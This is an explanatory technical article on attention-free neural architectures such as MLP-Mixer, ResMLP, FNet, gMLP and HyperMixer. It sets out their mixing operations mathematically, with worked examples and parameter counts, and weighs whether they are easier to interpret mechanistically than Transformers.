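# Attention-free architectures such as MLP-Mixer compared with Transformers for interpretability

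## What are attention-free models, and what would it mean to interpret one?

An attention-free model is a neural network that processes sequences or images without attention, the central operation of the Transformer. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are Transformers, and most research on the inner workings of neural networks now concerns Transformers. Attention moves information between parts of an input, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby et al., 2021) proposed an image classifier that moves information between patches with an older, simpler component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which consists of two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them. The classifier was nearly as accurate as the Transformers of the time, and several similar designs followed.

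Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out how it produces its outputs. Attention-free models interest them because these models have fewer kinds of parts, which should make them easier to interpret, though that depends on what the parts do and what counts as understanding them.

### Inside a Transformer block

Transformers and attention-free models both start by representing the input as a table. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and small square patches in an image model. Each token is represented by a vector of numbers, and these vectors form the rows of a table $X$ with $S$ rows, one per token, and $C$ columns. Each column is called a channel and contains the same coordinate of every token's vector. For example, the base-size Mixer with 16-pixel patches turns an image of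 224 by 224 pixels into a table of 196 rows and 768 columns.

A Transformer sends this table through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer and an MLP, and each of these adds its output to the table:

$$X' = X + \mathrm{Attn}(X), \qquad X'' = X' + \mathrm{MLP}(X').$$

(The formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) Each layer only adds to the table, so the table at any depth equals the original token vectors plus all the layer outputs so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. A layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its result back through another, so a late layer can use information that a much earlier layer added.

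An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three vectors for every token, a query, a key and a value, and compares every query with every key:

$$Q = XW_Q, \quad K = XW_K, \quad V = XW_V, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A\,V\,W_O.$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The result $A$ is the attention pattern, a table of $S$ by $S$ weights in which the entry $A_{ij}$ says how much position $i$ reads from position $j$. (In a language model a position can read only from itself and from earlier positions.)

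Writing out $V$ turns the output into $A\,X\,(W_V W_O)$. The pattern $A$ multiplies the table $X$ from the left and so combines rows, which is token mixing. The product $W_V W_O$ multiplies it from the right and acts on each token's vector separately. Elhage and colleagues conclude that where a head gets information from is separable from what information it moves. The network computes $A$ from the tokens of each new input, while $W_V W_O$ stays the same.

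The same MLP then processes each token separately. It maps a token's vector $h$ to $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number individually. The outputs of $\sigma$ are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as channels. This is pure channel mixing, since no information passes between positions.

### Two ways of doing without attention

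The most direct replacement for attention keeps a mixing matrix, but its entries are learned during training and then fixed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes MLP-Mixer as a network with a static learned matrix in place of attention. Such models have fixed mixing, meaning that position 5 draws on position 9 through the same weights whatever the two positions contain.

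MLP-Mixer runs a small MLP down each column of the table, so every channel passes through the same learned mixture of positions. The survey *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift* (2021) reports that ResMLP, which appeared a few days later, cuts the token-mixing MLP from two layers of weights to one. *MLP-GAN for Brain Vessel Image Segmentation* (2022), a medical-imaging paper that builds on Mixer, describes gMLP's spatial gating unit, which passes half of the channels through a learned linear map across positions and multiplies the other half by the result. FNet uses no trained weights to mix positions and instead applies a Fourier transform, a standard mathematical operation.

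Mamba and RWKV use recurrence instead. They process a sequence one token at a time and maintain a hidden state, a running summary of earlier tokens. An earlier token can affect a later one only through this state. Mamba computes from each token how much of the state to keep. RWKV updates its state with a form of linear attention, which replaces the comparison of every pair of positions with a running total. These models have no attention pattern in the Transformer's sense, but what a position contributes still depends on the content of the sequence. Findings about Mamba therefore cannot be assumed to hold for Mixer, even though both are called "attention-free".

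### Three things "interpretable" can mean

An architecture can gain in one kind of interpretability while it loses in another, so it helps to separate them.

One way to interpret a model is to read its trained weights directly. Elhage and colleagues did this for very small Transformers, using algebra and without observing the network run. If a language model has no layers between its input and output matrices, multiplying the two gives a table of how strongly each token predicts the next one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With a single attention layer and no MLPs, they could still expand the weights into tables of patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an A earlier in the text makes C more likely after B.

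A network can also be called interpretable if a person can find and name its features, the units of its internal activity that correspond to some concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron for "blue". The neuron should be strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Changing its value by hand should also push the output towards or away from blue-related concepts, because otherwise the label would be based only on a correlation.

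The most demanding standard is a circuit confirmed by intervention. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. The usual example is induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a two-layer Transformer without MLPs, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer uses that information to attend to C and copies it to the output.

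To test such an account, researchers use activation patching. They run the network on an input $x$, replace the activity of the suspected components $S$ with activity $\tilde h_S$ from another run (one in which the sequence does not repeat, for instance), and measure the change

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $M$ scores the output, for example by how far the right answer leads a wrong one. A circuit is necessary if the behaviour suffers when researchers knock the circuit out. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when they replace everything else. Barez and colleagues report that few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. Careful explanations can also turn out to be partial. For small networks trained on the operations of mathematical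 groups, Chughtai and colleagues published one account of the learned algorithm in 2023, Stander and colleagues argued for a different one in 2024, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete.

### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Some neurons each represent a single feature, as early researchers hoped all neurons would. But many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things with no evident connection, which makes features harder to find. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads have the same problem.

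The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular, and a network can use these as long as few features are active at a time. For example, a network can represent three features in a plane as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero leaves only the first feature. When the first two are active together, they interfere, and each measures only 0.5 instead of 1.

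Transformers are under considerable pressure to pack many features into few dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer Transformer, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by 100 to 1, and all of them communicate through it. However, superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

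If features are directions and not neurons, one needs a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

$$z = \phi(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad \text{minimise } \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

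The vector $z$ has more entries than $h$, often many times more. The first term of the objective favors accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a direction, which researchers name by looking at the inputs on which the matching entry of $z$ is large.

Autoencoders have produced features that are much easier to name than neurons, but these features belong to the autoencoder, which can fit the network poorly. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which replacing GPT-4 activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable the features are when a sentence is reworded. In the worst layer of GPT-2, swapping one content word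 for a synonym could reduce the overlap between the twenty strongest features before and after to 0.27, where 1 means identical sets. Part of that instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed under 21 per cent of these small rewordings.

### The case for comparing, and the objection to it

There is a plausible argument that an attention-free network is easier to understand than a Transformer in at least one of these senses. A Mixer contains MLPs and little else, so a researcher has mainly one kind of component to understand, and can inspect the token-mixing weights without choosing an input. With attention, a researcher has to explain which tokens each head attends to on each input, and why.

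Removing attention takes away the part of a Transformer that researchers read most readily and leaves the MLPs, which they find hardest. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues restricted their study to Transformers without MLPs, partly because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far". In 2025, Boix-Adsera's *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* still called the MLP arguably one of the least understood parts of the Transformer, and contrasted it with attention, whose patterns one can at least plot. Ladner and Althoff write that an attention layer can usually be interpreted directly, while the neurons of an MLP are entangled. Researchers dispute how far attention patterns explain a model's behaviour, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats the patterns as a source of hypotheses that still need causal tests. MLPs usually lack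 even a comparable plot from which to form hypotheses.

Token-mixing MLPs may be easier to interpret than the channel-mixing MLPs that have given researchers so much trouble. No one knows in advance what a channel of the residual stream means, but a token-mixing MLP takes positions as its inputs, and a position such as "the patch in the top left corner" is already meaningful. Current practice also gives some reason to think fixed mixing would help. Circuit Tracer, a method that maps how features influence one another on a given prompt, holds the attention patterns constant while it computes those influences, so it leaves unexplained why each head attended where it did. ResMLP and Mixer have no attention patterns to hold constant, though the nonlinearity inside Mixer's token-mixing MLP would bring back some of the same difficulty.

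Tolstikhin and colleagues presented Mixer as a simple and competitive vision model, and the case for choosing architectures for their interpretability comes from other work. Sharkey and colleagues argue that training a network purely for performance and interpreting it afterwards may be the wrong order if one wants both, and that a network designed to be easy to decompose would not need a separate decomposition step. Barez and colleagues also treat interpretability by design as a distinct research programme. Both groups acknowledge in their surveys that results so far are mixed. Training only minimises the loss, so a design that allows superposition will probably end up with it. An activation function called SoLU, which makes neurons compete so that a few dominate, produced more neurons with a single meaning. But other features remained compressed into the weakly active neurons, and the next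 normalisation step amplified them again.

Another objection is that lessons from an unusual architecture may not carry over to the Transformers that people use. Barez and colleagues note that researchers developed nearly all current methods on Transformers, and they leave open how many of the findings are specific to that architecture. Decent evidence suggests that networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar algorithms, but the evidence that they encode those algorithms in the same way is much weaker, so a named feature in a Mixer might have no counterpart in a Transformer. Nothing would need to transfer if developers used the more readable architecture in the first place, but that depends on whether it is accurate enough.

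## What do token-mixing and channel-mixing layers compute?

A Mixer layer applies one MLP to each column of the token table to mix tokens, then a second MLP to each row to mix channels.

Mixer builds the table the same way as the Vision Transformer (ViT), which applies ordinary Transformer blocks to images. The network cuts the image into square patches, lists each patch's pixel values (768 numbers for 16 by 16 pixels in three colours) and multiplies each list by the same trained matrix to produce a token. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels cut into $P$ by $P$ patches therefore gives $S = HW/P^2$ tokens.

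### One Mixer layer, step by step

Write $X_{*,i}$ for column $i$ of the table, which is one channel at all positions, and $X_{j,*}$ for row $j$, which is one token. Tolstikhin and colleagues define the layer by two equations:

$$U_{*,i} = X_{*,i} + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X)_{*,i}\big), \qquad i = 1,\dots,C,$$

$$Y_{j,*} = U_{j,*} + W_4\,\sigma\big(W_3\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(U)_{j,*}\big), \qquad j = 1,\dots,S.$$

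LayerNorm rescales each token's vector to mean zero and variance one, then applies a trained scale and offset to each channel. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ is GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. $W_1$ is a $D_S \times S$ matrix and $W_2$ is $S \times D_S$, so the token-mixing MLP has $D_S$ hidden units, each with one incoming weight per position. The channel-mixing MLP has $D_C$ hidden units, each with one incoming weight per channel.

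A Mixer layer normalises the table $X$, transposes it so that the channels become rows, runs an MLP on every row, transposes the result back and adds it to $X$. It then normalises the sum, runs a different MLP on every row without transposing, and adds the result to the sum. After the last layer, the network averages the token vectors and passes the average to a linear classifier.

All $C$ channels go through the same $W_1$ and $W_2$, and all $S$ tokens go through the same $W_3$ and $W_4$. Transformers ordinarily share an MLP across tokens too, but sharing one across channels is less common. To test whether this hurt performance, Tolstikhin and colleagues gave every channel its own token-mixing MLP, which multiplied the token-mixing parameters by $C$ and brought no noticeable improvement. Sharing across channels makes the weights easier to inspect, because each layer has one set of position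 weights instead of several hundred.

### A forward pass by hand

Take three tokens and two channels, with ReLU in place of GELU and without normalisation or biases. The input and the (invented) token-mixing weights are

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

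Hidden unit 1 computes token 2 minus token 1, and hidden unit 2 computes token 2 minus token 3. Channel 1 is the column $(1, 2, 0)$, so the units get $2-1=1$ and $2-0=2$. Both are positive and pass through ReLU unchanged, and $W_2$ turns them into $(1, 2, 3)$. Channel 2 is the column $(0, 1, 3)$. The same units now get $1-0=1$ and $1-3=-2$. ReLU sets the $-2$ to zero, and $W_2$ turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 0, 1)$. Adding these columns to the originals gives

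$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1+1 & 0+1 \\ 2+2 & 1+0 \\ 0+3 & 3+1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 4 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For channel mixing, suppose one hidden unit computes channel 1 minus channel 2, the other computes channel 2 minus channel 1, and $W_4$ is the identity. Token 1 is the row $(2, 1)$, so its hidden units compute 1 and $-1$. ReLU turns these into $(1, 0)$, and adding this to the token gives $(3, 1)$. Token 2 goes from $(4, 1)$ to $(7, 1)$, and token 3 from $(3, 4)$ to $(3, 5)$. With these weights, the MLP enlarges whichever channel is already larger in each token, independently of the other tokens. If this were the last layer, the classifier would receive the average of the three rows, about $(4.33, 2.33)$.

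### Fixed mixing as attention with a constant pattern

Without the nonlinearity, the two token-mixing matrices would combine into a single $S \times S$ matrix, $A = W_2W_1$, and the layer would add $AX$ to the table $X$. An attention head adds $A(X)\,X\,W$, where $W = W_VW_O$ and the pattern $A(X)$ is computed from the tokens. Linear token mixing is therefore an attention head whose pattern doesn't depend on $X$ and whose $W$ is the identity.

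The entries of $A$ can also be negative, unlike softmax weights, so a layer can subtract one patch from another, as in the toy example. Linear fixed mixing applies the same $A$ to every channel, whereas each attention head selects channels with its own $W$.

A year before Mixer, *Synthesizer* (2020) reached almost the same layer by modifying the Transformer. It replaced the query-key comparison with other sources of weights to find out how much that comparison matters. One version, the Random Synthesizer, uses a weight matrix that does not depend on the input. A note in a later edition equates Mixers with Random Synthesizers, except that Synthesizer applies a softmax to its matrix and uses several heads. The Dense Synthesizer, which the survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) also describes, falls between the Random Synthesizer and attention. A small network uses the receiving token's content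 to compute a row of $N$ weights, one per position, without comparing that token with the ones it reads from.

The description of Mixer as a static matrix in attention's place leaves out the nonlinearity between $W_1$ and $W_2$. In the toy example, both hidden units were active in channel 1 and only unit 1 was active in channel 2. The matrices that actually multiplied the two columns were therefore different:

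$$A_{\text{channel 1}} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{channel 2}} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In channel 1, token 2 reads from token 3 with weight $-1$. In channel 2, it reads nothing from token 3, even though both channels use the same $W_1$ and $W_2$ and token 3 has the largest value in channel 2.

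The same holds exactly for GELU, which multiplies a number $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Writing $\hat x_i$ for the normalised column $i$ and leaving out biases, the effective mixing matrix for channel $i$ is

$$A_i(X) = W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\Phi(W_1\hat x_i)\big)\,W_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{D_S} g_{ki}\; b_k a_k^{\top},$$

where $a_k$ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit $k$, $b_k$ holds its outgoing weights, and $g_{ki}$ is a gate between 0 and 1. So the network builds every mixing matrix out of the same $D_S$ fixed pieces, and the input only decides how strongly each piece counts.

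The gates in a token-mixing MLP depend on the input much more narrowly than attention does. The gate for channel 5 depends on the values of channel 5 across the image (and, through LayerNorm, on the overall scale of each token). An attention head can compare any combination of channels in one token with any combination in another, which a single token-mixing MLP cannot do. Mixer counts as fixed mixing in the sense that its weights are the same for every image, but finding out what moved between two patches on a given image requires running the network and looking at the gates.

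### A very wide MLP with repeated weights

The table has a second description as one long vector. Stack the columns of $X$ on top of each other and call the result $\mathrm{vec}(X)$. In the toy example it is $(1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 3)$. For a token-mixing matrix $A$ and a channel-mixing matrix $V$ with two channels,

$$\mathrm{vec}(AX) = \begin{pmatrix} A & 0 \\ 0 & A \end{pmatrix}\mathrm{vec}(X), \qquad \mathrm{vec}(XV) = \begin{pmatrix} v_{11}I & v_{21}I \\ v_{12}I & v_{22}I \end{pmatrix}\mathrm{vec}(X),$$

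where $I$ is the 3 by 3 identity. In general these big matrices are the Kronecker products $I_C \otimes A$ and $V^{\top} \otimes I_S$, which means that each entry of the left factor multiplies a full copy of the right one. Hayase and Karakida (2023), in *Understanding MLP-Mixer as a Wide and Sparse MLP*, use this to rewrite the whole network as an ordinary MLP of width $SC$. The token-mixing half, for instance, becomes $(I_C \otimes W_2)\,\sigma\big((I_C \otimes W_1)\,x\big)$ with $x = \mathrm{vec}(X)$.

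Only one in $C$ entries of $I_C \otimes A$ can be non-zero, and only one in $S$ entries of $V^{\top} \otimes I_S$. Most of these entries are copies of others. In the 6 by 6 token-mixing matrix above, 18 of the 36 entries can be non-zero, and they take only nine distinct values. With 196 tokens and 512 channels, the equivalent MLP is 100,352 units wide. A dense layer of that width would need about ten billion weights, compared with 38,416 for a square token-mixing matrix.

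Hayase and Karakida argue that this sparsity explains why Mixers do better than plain MLPs. To test this, they trained small Mixers on CIFAR-10 and compared their hidden activations with those of MLPs in which a random mask held most weights at zero. A Mixer with 64 tokens and 64 channels resembled an MLP that kept one weight in 64 much more closely than it resembled a dense MLP. They also built "random permuted" Mixers, which shuffle the entries of the long vector before and after each mixing step, with the shuffles fixed throughout training. A shuffled Mixer has as many weights and as many zeros as a normal one, but its blocks no longer correspond to tokens and channels. Its error fell with increasing width much as a normal Mixer's did. Shallow shuffled Mixers did worse than normal ones, and deeper ones matched or beat them.

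People can attach a meaning to a token-mixing weight because the architecture keeps positions separate from channels. In the shuffling experiments, the accuracy of sufficiently deep networks did not depend on this separation, so the designers could have chosen an uninterpretable arrangement that worked as well. "Sparse" here means only that the architecture fixes which weights are zero before training. It does not imply that few neurons are active at a time or that each neuron represents one thing.

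The long-vector form also connects Mixer to Monarch matrices, which are products of two block-diagonal matrices with a reordering between them. Hayase and Karakida show that if a Mixer has no nonlinearity between a token-mixing matrix and a channel-mixing matrix, their combined effect is a Monarch matrix with identical blocks. *Monarch Mixer* (2023) uses Monarch matrices for both mixing steps so that computation grows more slowly than the square of the sequence length or width.

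### In what sense a Mixer is a convolutional network

Tolstikhin and colleagues presented Mixer as an architecture without convolutions, the main operation in earlier image models. A convolution applies one small set of weights, the kernel, at every position in an image. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), replied on Twitter that Mixer was not exactly convolution-free. The blog post *Is MLP-Mixer a CNN in Disguise?* reviews the exchange, rewrites the whole Mixer layer with convolution commands, and agrees with Ross Wightman, the author of a widely used library of image models, that the matter is one of semantics.

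Whether MLP-Mixer uses convolutions is partly a matter of semantics, but the answer also depends on the part of the network. LeCun was right that two of its operations are convolutions. Cutting an image into patches and multiplying each by the same matrix is a convolution with a 16 by 16 kernel that moves 16 pixels at a time, and the published code implements it that way. Channel mixing is a convolution with a 1 by 1 kernel because it applies the same weights at every position.

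Token mixing is different. Tolstikhin and colleagues concede that one can call it a convolution whose kernel covers the entire image and which all channels share. But such a kernel has nowhere left to slide. In a convolution, the weight between two positions depends only on the offset between them, so a pattern gets the same treatment wherever it appears. A token-mixing matrix has a separate weight for every pair of positions. Yu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Token-Mixing MLP for MLP-based Vision Backbone*, show what one would have to add. They force the matrix to be circulant, which for three tokens means

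$$A = \begin{pmatrix} w_0 & w_2 & w_1 \\ w_1 & w_0 & w_2 \\ w_2 & w_1 & w_0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of the token-mixing weight matrix is the previous row shifted by one place, so the layer treats all positions alike and needs only 196 weights for 196 tokens instead of 38,416. Because CNNs that process channels separately normally give each channel its own kernel, Yu and colleagues use a separate matrix for each of eight groups of channels, which gives up a little of the saving in weights.

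An experiment by Tolstikhin and colleagues shows that Mixer behaves differently from CNNs. They trained a Mixer and a ResNet, a standard CNN, on 300 million images after rearranging the patches of every image, and the pixels inside each patch, in the same way. The Mixer learned exactly as well as on normal images, because a column of $W_1$ can belong to any patch and training just assigns the columns differently. The ResNet, which depends on neighbouring pixels belonging together, lost much of its accuracy. When the pixels were scattered across the whole image instead, accuracy fell by about 45 per cent for the Mixer and about 75 per cent for the ResNet. The Mixer's loss presumably comes from the patch embedding, which is a true convolution and relies on all patches having similar contents.

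Mixer's token mixing is a convolution only in a sense broad enough to include any fully connected layer. A trained Mixer may still have weights that resemble a convolution, but it would have to learn them from the data.

### Counting the parameters

Mixer-S/16, the small model with 16-pixel patches, splits a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 tokens. It has eight layers, each with 512 channels, 256 hidden units for token mixing and 2,048 for channel mixing. The table compares one of these layers with a Transformer layer of the same width, in which attention needs four 512-by-512 matrices for queries, keys, values and output.

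| Weights in one layer | Mixer-S/16 | Transformer of width 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Token mixing | 2 × 196 × 256 = 100,352 | 4 × 512 × 512 = 1,048,576 |
| Channel mixing | 2 × 512 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 | 2 × 512 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 |
| Share of token mixing | 4.6% | 33.3% |

Eight Mixer layers have 17.58 million weights. The patch embedding adds 768 × 512, or 0.39 million, for a total of 17.97 million. Biases and normalisation bring this to the 18 million that Tolstikhin and colleagues report without the classifier. Eight Transformer layers with the same patch embedding would have 25.6 million. At equal width and depth, the Transformer therefore has over 40 per cent more parameters, so a comparison at equal size needs a deeper or wider Mixer.

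Token-mixing weights, whose inputs are identifiable positions, make up less than 5 per cent of the weights in a Mixer layer, which limits how much they can help interpretability. The rest belong to a channel-mixing MLP, a component that Transformers also have and that researchers have found hardest to understand. This MLP holds two thirds of the weights in a Transformer layer, compared with more than 95 per cent in a Mixer layer. Token mixing accounts for a larger share of the computation than of the weights, because the network applies each token-mixing weight once per channel and each channel-mixing weight once per token, but that share is still only about 11 per cent of the multiplications in these layers.

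These proportions depend on the length of the input, because the size of a token-mixing layer depends on the number of tokens and not on the number of channels, while the size of an attention layer depends only on the number of channels. Tolstikhin and colleagues say that Mixer's computation grows linearly with the number of patches, while the survey *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift* says that it grows with the square. Both are right under their own assumptions, since Tolstikhin and colleagues choose the number of hidden units independently of the number of patches (the small model has 256 with either 49 or 196 patches), and the survey assumes that it is a fixed multiple of the number of patches.

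### Order and length

A Transformer needs position embeddings, vectors that mark each token's place, because attention computes its pattern from the contents of the tokens alone. Without them, reordering the tokens only reorders the output vectors of an unmasked attention layer, and their average stays the same. Mixer uses no position embeddings because the weights of its token-mixing MLP are already tied to particular positions. Swapping the first two tokens in the hand-worked example gives the rows $(3,1)$, $(4,0)$ and $(1,5)$, and the average moves from $(4.33, 2.33)$ to $(2.67, 2)$. This is consistent with the experiment with rearranged patches, because training works equally well with any order, but the trained network depends on the order it was trained with.

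Position-specific weights also fix the length of the input. $W_1$ has one column per position, so a Mixer for 196 patches has no weights for a 197th. This matters because image models often gain accuracy from a final round of training on larger images. When each side of the image grows by a whole factor $K$, Tolstikhin and colleagues divide the larger image into $K^2$ parts, each with the original number of patches. They then place $K^2$ copies of $W_1$ along the diagonal of a larger matrix, with zeros elsewhere, and do the same for $W_2$. At 448 by 448 pixels, where $K = 2$, the enlarged Mixer initially mixes tokens only within each quarter of the image, and further training is needed to connect the quarters.

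The problem is worse with text, because sentences vary in length and the same relation between words can occur at any position. *HyperMixer* (Mai, Pannatier et al., 2022) notes that every text can be padded to a maximum length, but that what a Mixer learns about one pair of positions does not carry over to another. If it learns to connect an adjective in position 4 with a noun in position 5, it still has to learn the same connection for positions 14 and 15.

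### ResMLP, FNet, gMLP and HyperMixer

ResMLP (Touvron, Bojanowski and Caron, 2021) is the simplest case of fixed mixing. It reduces token mixing to a single matrix $A$ and replaces LayerNorm, which divides by a quantity that depends on the token, with a trained scale and offset for each channel. The token-mixing step is therefore strictly linear. It has no gates, and $A$ fully describes how it combines the patches within each image.

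*FNet* (2021) applies its untrained Fourier transform along the sequence and again along the channels, and keeps the real part of the result. *FNetAR* (2021) writes out a simpler version that transforms only the sequence. Counting positions from zero, the weight between positions $i$ and $j$ is then

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi ij}{N}\right).$$

With four tokens, position 0 receives half the sum of all four, and position 2 receives half the alternating sum with signs $+,-,+,-$. Positions 1 and 3 receive identical mixtures, and only the residual connection distinguishes them, by adding each token's own vector. This matrix is fixed before training, so the network learns only its embeddings and channel-mixing MLPs.

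The two papers interpret the result differently. *FNet* suggests that alternate layers transform the data into the frequency domain and back, so the MLPs between them would act alternately as multiplications and convolutions. *FNetAR* disputes this because the residual connection adds transformed and untransformed data together, and instead describes the layer as a rule for sampling different combinations of the input. This objection seems sound for any network with residual connections. It also shows that knowing the mixing matrix exactly is not enough to tell what a layer does for the network.

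gMLP has one kind of block where Mixer has two MLPs. Liu, Dai and colleagues define it in *Pay Attention to MLPs* (2021) as

$$Z = \sigma(XU), \qquad \tilde Z = Z_1 \odot (WZ_2 + b), \qquad Y = \tilde Z V,$$

again without residual connections and normalisation. Here $U$ expands the number of channels, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the two halves of the expanded table, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $V$ reduces the number of channels again. $W$ is the only part that mixes tokens. At position $i$, a channel with value $z_i$ in $Z_1$ receives what position $j$ holds in the matching channel of $Z_2$ with weight $z_iW_{ij}$. The content of the receiving token can thus turn the whole mixture up, down or off, but it cannot redirect it from one position to another. Liu and colleagues express the difference from attention by counting factors. Attention multiplies three quantities that depend on the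 input, a query at $i$ and a key and a value at $j$. The gating unit multiplies two.

Training starts with $W$ near zero and $b$ at one, so the block at first processes each token separately and only gradually learns to mix information between positions. A drawback is that the size of $W$ grows with the square of the number of tokens. *VeloxNet* (2026), which applies the gating unit to image classification on small devices, notes that this still takes few resources compared with a dense layer across channels when there are far fewer tokens than channels.

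HyperMixer keeps the shape of Mixer's token-mixing MLP but generates the weights from the input. A small network, shared across positions, takes the vector of token $j$, usually with a position embedding, and produces the row of weights that connects token $j$ to the $d'$ hidden units. The rows for all $N$ tokens form a matrix $G$. If the incoming and outgoing weights are the same, which Mai and colleagues found useful for saving parameters, the layer computes $G\,\sigma(G^{\top}X)$. A longer text adds rows to $G$, so the input length need not be fixed, and the amount of computation grows linearly with it.

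Without the nonlinearity, HyperMixer's mixing matrix is $GG^{\top}$. Its entry for tokens $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of a vector computed from token $i$ and a vector computed from token $j$, which is an attention score without the softmax. Mai and colleagues attribute HyperMixer's results to its ability to approximate an attention-like function. HyperMixer consists entirely of MLPs, but its mixing is input-dependent, so its successes are not evidence for fixed mixing.

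### A left-to-right Mixer

All of these layers must be modified to work in a language model like GPT, which predicts each token from the ones before it and trains on all positions in a text at once. If the output at position 3 can depend on the token at position 4 during training, the model can copy the answer. Transformers prevent this by masking the attention pattern. In a Mixer, the token-mixing weights are the pattern, so one can mask the weights.

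Badger (2024), in *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval*, does this by setting every weight above the diagonal of the token-mixing matrix to zero, during training and afterwards:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} a_{11} & 0 & 0 \\ a_{21} & a_{22} & 0 \\ a_{31} & a_{32} & a_{33} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The output at position $n$ depends only on tokens 1 to $n$ and is trained to predict token $n+1$, as in a Transformer. Badger also replaces the two-layer token-mixing MLP with a single linear map, because every hidden unit in the original MLP takes input from all positions and feeds all positions, so it could pass information about later tokens to earlier positions. A masked mixer is therefore closer to ResMLP than to MLP-Mixer, and its token mixing has no input-dependent gates, except in versions that add further components.

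*Monarch Mixer* prevents positions from depending on later ones without using a mask. It treats multiplication by a Monarch matrix as polynomial evaluation and interpolation, and derives conditions on the polynomials that guarantee this property. gMLP and FNet mostly don't need this restriction, since their language versions follow BERT, a Transformer that fills in missing words from the context on both sides. Badger's masked mixer still has a fixed context window, because each row of its token-mixing matrix contains the weights for one position in the text. A matrix for 512 tokens has 131,328 weights on and below the diagonal.

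## How accurate are attention-free models at the same number of parameters?

For interpretability, the most relevant comparison is between models with the same number of parameters, because a Mixer that needed twice as many weights to match a Transformer's accuracy would also leave researchers with twice as many weights to explain. Published comparisons usually hold something else equal, such as training time or the number and width of the layers.

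### What "equal size" can mean

Two models can be matched on parameters, training compute, memory use, training data or loss, but matching them on one usually leaves them unequal on others. For example, Tolstikhin and colleagues trained two Mixers of almost the same size, L/32 with 206 million parameters and L/16 with 207 million. L/16 uses smaller patches, so it runs its channel-mixing MLPs on four times as many tokens, and it took almost twice as much computing time to train. L/16 correctly classified 84.05 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories, compared with 80.67 per cent for L/32. Equal parameter counts make a comparison fair only if the models also split their inputs into the same number of tokens.

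For some designs, the number of parameters is ambiguous. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a comparison of token-mixing layers in tiny Greek and English language models, includes networks that run the same block several times. Such a network stores one set of weights but does the computation of a deeper network. Mixture-of-experts models store many MLPs but send each token through only a few of them. The models compared below have neither feature.

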